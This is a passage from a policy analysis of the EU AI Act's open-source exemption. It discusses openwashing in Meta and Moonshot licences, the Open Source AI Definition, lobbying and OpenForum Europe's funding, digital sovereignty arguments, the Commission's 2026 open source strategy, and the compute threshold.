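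Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) argues that publishing weights gives everyone access to strong models and helps safety research. It calls the model "open-weight" and says the licence has "limited commercial terms". This label is more accurate than the one Meta used for Llama, so much of the openwashing complaint does not apply to this model.

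The licence is no closer to open source. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy the model in their products. Users must also accept a use policy and display "Built with Muse", and the terms extend to the model's output. Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms. Under the Commission's guidelines, the revenue limit alone should rule out the exemption.

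Muse Spark Open may be above the compute threshold as well. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, so by the same formula it would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Meta's announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens.

Muse Glimmer is the more useful test of the law. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence with no limit on the user's size or purpose. If Glimmer is below the threshold and Meta publishes the required information about its design and use, Meta can claim the exemption without revealing more about the training data than the summary requires. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned about this outcome.

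Chinese developers also use restrictive terms. IntuitionLabs reports that a company selling access to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a service needs an agreement with Moonshot if revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. That looks like the separate commercial licence that the Commission rules out. Large companies using the earlier Kimi K2 only have to credit Moonshot, which is easier to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines because they allow attribution requirements.

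### OpenForum Europe and the Open Source AI Definition

OpenForum Europe (OFE) also opposes openwashing. Its main statement on the subject welcomed the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published in October 2024 to settle which AI systems count as open source. OFE said OSI's work was crucial to keeping the meaning of "open" clear and countering "attempts of 'open-washing'". The statement didn't name Meta or any other company, or ask the EU to make the definition the legal test.

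The definition carries over software's four freedoms to use, study, modify and share. OFE explained that permission to modify a model is not enough, because people can't read weights as they read source code. The definition therefore also requires developers to provide "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to publish the data itself. OFE defended this approach by arguing that training data raises legal and technical problems that are "almost always out of our control".

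The definition is stricter than the Act in some ways and looser in others.

| Feature of a release | AI Act exemption, as the Commission reads it | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Largest users need a special licence | Disqualifies | Disqualifies |
| Licence bans certain dangerous uses | Allowed if proportionate | Disqualifies |
| No detailed information about training data | Allowed, but a public summary is due | Disqualifies |
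| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Disqualifies | No effect |

Some supporters of the definition want it to guide European policy. In *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, a 2025 talk at the FOSDEM developer conference, Maris blamed the exemption for a wave of openwashing and offered the definition as a solution. Adopting it would close the gap that Muse Glimmer illustrates, since a model with an Apache licence would also need to provide information about its data. It would also remove the exemption from models whose licences ban dangerous uses, although the Commission wanted to allow such licences.

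### Yes or no, or a matter of degree?

OFE most praised the definition for its binary test, saying that "Open Source is not a gradient, it is a binary." Either people have the four freedoms or they don't, and OFE feared that degrees of openness would blur this test and disrupt open innovation. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue instead that openness has many parts, each of which can be more or less complete, and that dividing systems into open and closed discards most of the evidence.

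BloomZ is a good example in favour of grading openness. The licence for its weights restricts harmful uses, so a strict yes-or-no test puts it in the same category as Llama 2. But BloomZ's developers disclosed far more than Meta did, so a researcher choosing between the two models would learn much more from the graded assessment.

Grading also has a weakness, which supports OFE's position. The licence is one of the study's 14 equally weighted dimensions, so a developer could score 13 out of 14 and still forbid all commercial use. For a company that wants to build a product, the missing point would matter more than the other 13. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse recognise that scores can be gamed and that different purposes may need different weights. They also suggest that regulators could sort the scores into bands, like the EU's energy labels.

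A law needs a cut-off to determine whether a duty applies. A yes-or-no test works for rights, because a licence either lets a business use the model or doesn't. But information about data comes in degrees, so anyone applying the definition still has to judge how much is sufficient. OFE accepted that the answer would change with technology and experience.

A stricter standard would require developers to publish the training data, and there is good evidence that the data itself is useful. With only a description of Pythia's training text, outsiders could have looked for likely causes of gender bias but could not have repeated the pronoun experiment. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that auditors found misogynistic and pornographic material in the data behind image generators because the datasets were open. OFE itself argued for data information so that users could study a model for bias and remove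 it, and access to the data helps most with those tasks.

Requiring developers to publish all their training data, however, would prevent some models from ever being open source, even if their developers gave away everything else. A hospital couldn't legally publish the patient records it used to train a model, and many developers have no right to redistribute the copyrighted text they use. The definition's compromise lets such models qualify, but makes it impossible for outsiders to check some claims about them. OFE called the approach "sensible" and good enough for current systems, but said that parts of version 1.0 needed further work and that it would review the requirements with OSI.

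## Whether the exemption serves large firms or European independence

The dispute over what counts as open source is partly about money, because a developer whose model qualifies is exempt from some duties. Critics suspect that large technology companies benefit most. Their charge combines three claims that need separate evidence: that these companies lobbied for the exemption, that they benefit from it, and that defenders such as OpenForum Europe (OFE) depend on their money. OFE and its allies argue nearly the opposite, that open technology frees Europe from dependence on the same companies.

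### The lobbying record

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* has the most detailed evidence on lobbying. The group, which campaigns in Brussels against corporate influence, published it in late 2023 during the final negotiations on the Act. It counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had registered in 2023, up to 12 October. Two-thirds of these (185) were with companies and trade associations, compared with 56% from 2019 to 2022. The imbalance was greater at the Commission, where senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

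These figures show only who had access. To find out what companies asked for, Corporate Europe Observatory used position papers it obtained from the Swedish government. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. Both opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material, and Meta said the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". Meta also sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of articles.

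All these demands concerned foundation models in general, so the relief the companies sought would have covered their closed models too. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no request for an open-source exemption. The closest was Microsoft's request to exempt foundation models that nobody had placed on the market, whatever their licence. The exemption gives the companies none of the relief they wanted on copyright, because it leaves those duties in place.

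GitHub, which Microsoft owns, openly asked for the exemption. It signed the April 2023 letter with OFE and the longer paper that followed in July, both alongside non-profit groups. GitHub had its own reason to want the exemption, because it hosts projects that the rules would have affected, so its signatures don't show that Microsoft directed the campaign.

European companies also lobbied. Mistral, a French start-up that then had 18 employees, opened a Brussels office in summer 2023 and put a former French digital minister, Cédric O, in charge of EU relations. France, Germany and Italy later opposed binding rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* attributes this turnaround to the American companies, but France and Germany also had their own AI start-ups to protect.

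*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, says that the three countries' preference for self-regulation prevailed in the final Act. That is an overstatement, because the Act contains binding duties backed by fines. SOMO also reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million lobbying on EU technology rules in 2025, and that in the first half of that year large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day, most often about AI. SOMO links this lobbying to the Digital Omnibus, but legislators left the open-source exemption almost unchanged in that law.

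### What the waived duties are worth

Large companies can benefit from the exemption even if they never asked for it. It doesn't cover their most powerful models, which exceed the compute threshold, or models released under licences such as Llama's. But some of their smaller models could benefit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is below the threshold and has an Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's Muse Glimmer has the same licence, but its training compute is less certain.

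Small developers gain far more from the exemption relative to their resources, because much of the waived paperwork takes about as long in a small organisation as in a large one. If the technical documentation takes one person six months, that is nearly 3% of a year's work for a company of 18 people, as Mistral was in 2023, and less than 0.001% for a company of 70,000. A volunteer project may have nobody to write it.

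The comparison is less clear if providers value secrecy as well as avoiding work. Technical documentation must explain where the training data came from and how the provider selected it, and the AI Office can request that documentation. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta had all faced copyright lawsuits by 2023. A company in that position may care much more about keeping its data sources from a regulator than about the work of documenting them. EleutherAI published Pythia's data and code, so it had no data sources to keep secret.

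The duty to appoint an EU representative applies only to providers based outside the EU, so European developers gain nothing from its waiver. The waiver helps American non-profits such as EleutherAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Large American companies gain little, because they already have European subsidiaries that could act for them. Regulators lose a contact within their jurisdiction. Start-ups that build on exempt models can also be worse off, because they may get less information about those models.

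### Who supports OpenForum Europe

OFE is a small organisation. LobbyFacts' *OpenForum Europe AISBL (OFE)* reproduces its entry in the EU's Transparency Register, where it reported a budget of €370,573 for 2021, including 18% from two Commission grants of €33,500 and €32,600. The entry lists no corporate donors. OFE declared that all its members were individuals and that it did not represent commercial interests. These figures are old, and the entry may be outdated, since OpenForum Europe (2025) used a different registration number in a letter about EU funding for open source.

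The entry also lists only six meetings with commissioners, their advisers or heads of department since late 2014. The last was in February 2019, and none was about AI. Google had ten meetings on AI with commissioners and their advisers in 2023 alone. The entry leaves out meetings with lower-ranking officials, so OFE may have had more contact with the people who worked on the Act.

OFE receives corporate support. OpenForum Europe's *Supporters and partners* describes its backers as open source foundations, smaller European companies, "global industry players" and members of the open source community. *Linux Foundation Europe becomes OFE Supporter* names Linux Foundation Europe, Sony Europe and the German collaboration software company Nextcloud as supporters. Mozilla and the Matrix.org Foundation, which looks after a secure messaging system, joined in February 2024 (Nummelin Carlberg, 2024,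 *Mozilla and the Matrix.org Foundation join OFE as Supporters*). A year later, OpenForum Europe (2025) announced the Swiss email company Proton and the German Linux company SUSE as new supporters.

None of these announcements mentions Meta, but they aren't a complete list of OFE's supporters, so they don't show whether Meta is one. Meta is indirectly connected to OFE through Linux Foundation Europe, whose American parent, the Linux Foundation, has Meta, Microsoft and Google as platinum members, though paying the Linux Foundation a membership fee is not the same as donating to OFE.

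GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, has a closer connection. Its director of developer policy, Felix Reda, gave one of several "sponsor keynotes" at OFE's annual summit in January 2025, according to the programme in OpenForum Europe's *EU Open Source Policy Summit 2025*. GitHub therefore appears to have helped pay for OFE's main event less than two years after signing the letter with OFE.

OpenForum Europe calls itself "an independent, non-profit think tank" in *Support OFE*. It says some organisations give money as long-term partners and others contribute research, ideas or contacts. It does not say how much each supporter gives.

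SOMO criticises think tanks that take corporate money and call themselves independent, though it does not mention OFE. It accepts that their researchers may believe what they write, but objects that companies choose groups whose views already suit them and so give those views more reach than others. One American think tank with such funding, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called SOMO's suggestion "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it would have reached the same conclusions without the money. That reply answers a charge of bias but not SOMO's objection that corporate funding gives some views more reach.

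OFE's positions are better evidence of whose interests it serves than its list of supporters. It endorsed a definition of open source AI that Llama doesn't meet and condemned openwashing, which a group working for Meta would be unlikely to do. Mozilla, the Matrix.org Foundation, Proton and SUSE became supporters only after negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, so their formal support can't explain the letter of April 2023. OFE's wish to protect open repositories does match GitHub's interests, but OFE has promoted open source since 2002, before GitHub existed, and the two could easily have reached the same view independently.

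### The argument from sovereignty

Digital sovereignty means Europe's ability to choose, run and change its technology without depending on foreign suppliers. A European company that uses a closed American model usually sends its requests to computers the supplier controls. The supplier can raise the price, alter the model or end the service, either by choice or on its government's orders. A company that has downloaded an open model can run it on its own machines, train it further on its own data and build a product without asking permission. The copy still works even if the developer later regrets the release. Safety critics object to open models because nobody can recall them, but this also protects European users from being cut off.

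The risk became concrete in June 2026, when the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds and OpenAI agreed to withhold its latest release, according to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). Such an order could not disable a copy of an open model that a European company had already downloaded, but the company would still have to wait for someone to publish a better one.

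OFE has built its recent summits around this argument. The 2025 programme included a panel on open source AI as "Europe's Opportunity", with opening statements from Lucilla Sioli, who directed the Commission's AI Office, and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. In 2026 OFE devoted the whole event to "one clear proposition: open source delivers digital sovereignty" (OpenForum Europe, *EU Open Source Policy Summit*).

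Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI* reports that in November 2025 more than 40 organisations signed a letter, coordinated by Mozilla, to the French president, the German chancellor and the head of the Commission. They made the same case, writing that "Europe cannot buy sovereignty off a shelf, it has to build it" (reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter*, 2025).

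### What the 2026 strategy offers AI

OFE held its 2026 summit on 30 January, while the Commission was collecting views on a new open source strategy. Open Future's *European Open Digital Ecosystems and Digital Commons* (2026) reviewed the more than 1,600 responses. OFE was among the respondents that wanted governments to favour suppliers that give something back to open source, either by returning publicly funded code to the original project or by showing that they help to maintain it. GitHub suggested putting the Commission's open source office in charge of carrying out the strategy.

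The European Commission published the strategy on 3 June 2026 as part of its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). In *How the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*, three of OFE's policy advisers, Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026), described the package as the culmination of 23 years of work by OFE and the wider open source community. They thought the Commission had drawn on a 2021 study by OFE and Fraunhofer ISI, which estimated that each euro of public investment in open source returns four to five euros to the economy. The Commission cites the study, but for a point about the obstacles facing small firms. OFE therefore supplied some of the evidence, but its influence on the strategy's content is harder to establish.

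The Commission plans to support open-source AI models, "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", and software for AI agents. It prioritises open-source software for its AI Factories, which are publicly supported computing centres, and for the much larger Gigafactories it wants to add. It will also promote open source when funding AI in industries such as energy, healthcare and car manufacturing. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) list projects already under way, including ELLIOT (€25 million) and DVPS (€29 million), which are both building open models that handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and sensor readings.

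None of this changes the exemption, and the Commission refers to the AI Act's treatment of open models only in a footnote. The Commission also does not settle what counts as open source AI. It uses the Open Source Initiative's older definition of open source software, which does not cover weights or training data.

The Commission estimates that the whole strategy, of which AI is one part, needs €2 billion from public and private sources over seven years. That is about €286 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of the €264 billion the EU spends annually on IT products and services, most of them American and proprietary. Gates and colleagues called the sum a good start but too low, mainly because so much existing software needs maintenance. They said little about AI models. OpenForum Europe's priorities for its next summit, in January 2027, are public procurement, funding for the open source ecosystem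 and open hardware.

### Foreign models and foreign chips

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China or the United States, which weakens the claim that openness gives Europe sovereignty. A European hospital can run DeepSeek's model on its own computers as independently as it could run a French one. But it depends on DeepSeek to publish a successor, and it can't fully inspect the model because DeepSeek keeps the training data secret. Foreign developers can also exclude European companies from the start, as Meta did with Llama 4.

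In 2023, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Corporate Europe Observatory that he expected to see "European applications built on top of American foundation models". Open weights make this arrangement safer for the European firms, which can keep the version they built on, but don't make it less likely.

Europe also depends on foreign chips and data centres. By the Commission's figures, the EU produces only around 10% of the world's semiconductors. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three American companies hold more than 70%. Open weights reduce the dependence on American cloud companies, since a firm can move its copy of a model from an American data centre to a European one or to its own premises, but they don't reduce the dependence on foreign chips. The Commission wants a plant in the EU that can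 make advanced AI chips, but expects pilot production no earlier than 2030.

### Mistral, OpenEuroLLM and the limits of the exemption

Even if open models make Europe more independent, the exemption contributes only if it leads developers to publish more or better ones. It is most likely to do so for small companies with models below the threshold. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* reports that many European start-ups publish weights under open-source licences, and these firms have the most to gain from less paperwork. Their home market is also limited, since only 14% of EU companies used AI in 2024.

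Mistral, which the Commission presents as a "sovereign alternative to closed-source systems", benefits from the exemption only for some of its models. Mixtral 8x22B appears to qualify because it has an Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral Large 2 does not, because it is above the compute threshold and its licence allows only research and non-commercial use. The company also has ties to American firms, since its founders came from Meta and Google, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, is a major investor. These ties might affect Mistral's future decisions, but they don't allow anyone to withdraw weights it has already published.

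OpenEuroLLM is a public project to build models that work in all 24 official EU languages. The EU is paying €20 million of the project's €38 million cost, and the researchers use Europe's public supercomputers. They plan to publish the training data, code and evaluation methods as well as the weights, which would make their models far more open than Mistral's. The Commission describes these plans as aims and gives no results. The exemption is of little use to such a project, because its developers intend to publish much of what the technical documentation would contain.

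It would be worth even less to a European attempt to match the leading models. Each Gigafactory is supposed to have the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a reasonable rate for training on Nvidia's H100, the time needed to reach the Act's threshold is:

10^25 / (75,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^5 seconds

That is just under four days. An open model trained on a whole Gigafactory for longer would lose the exemption unless its provider rebutted the presumption of systemic risk.
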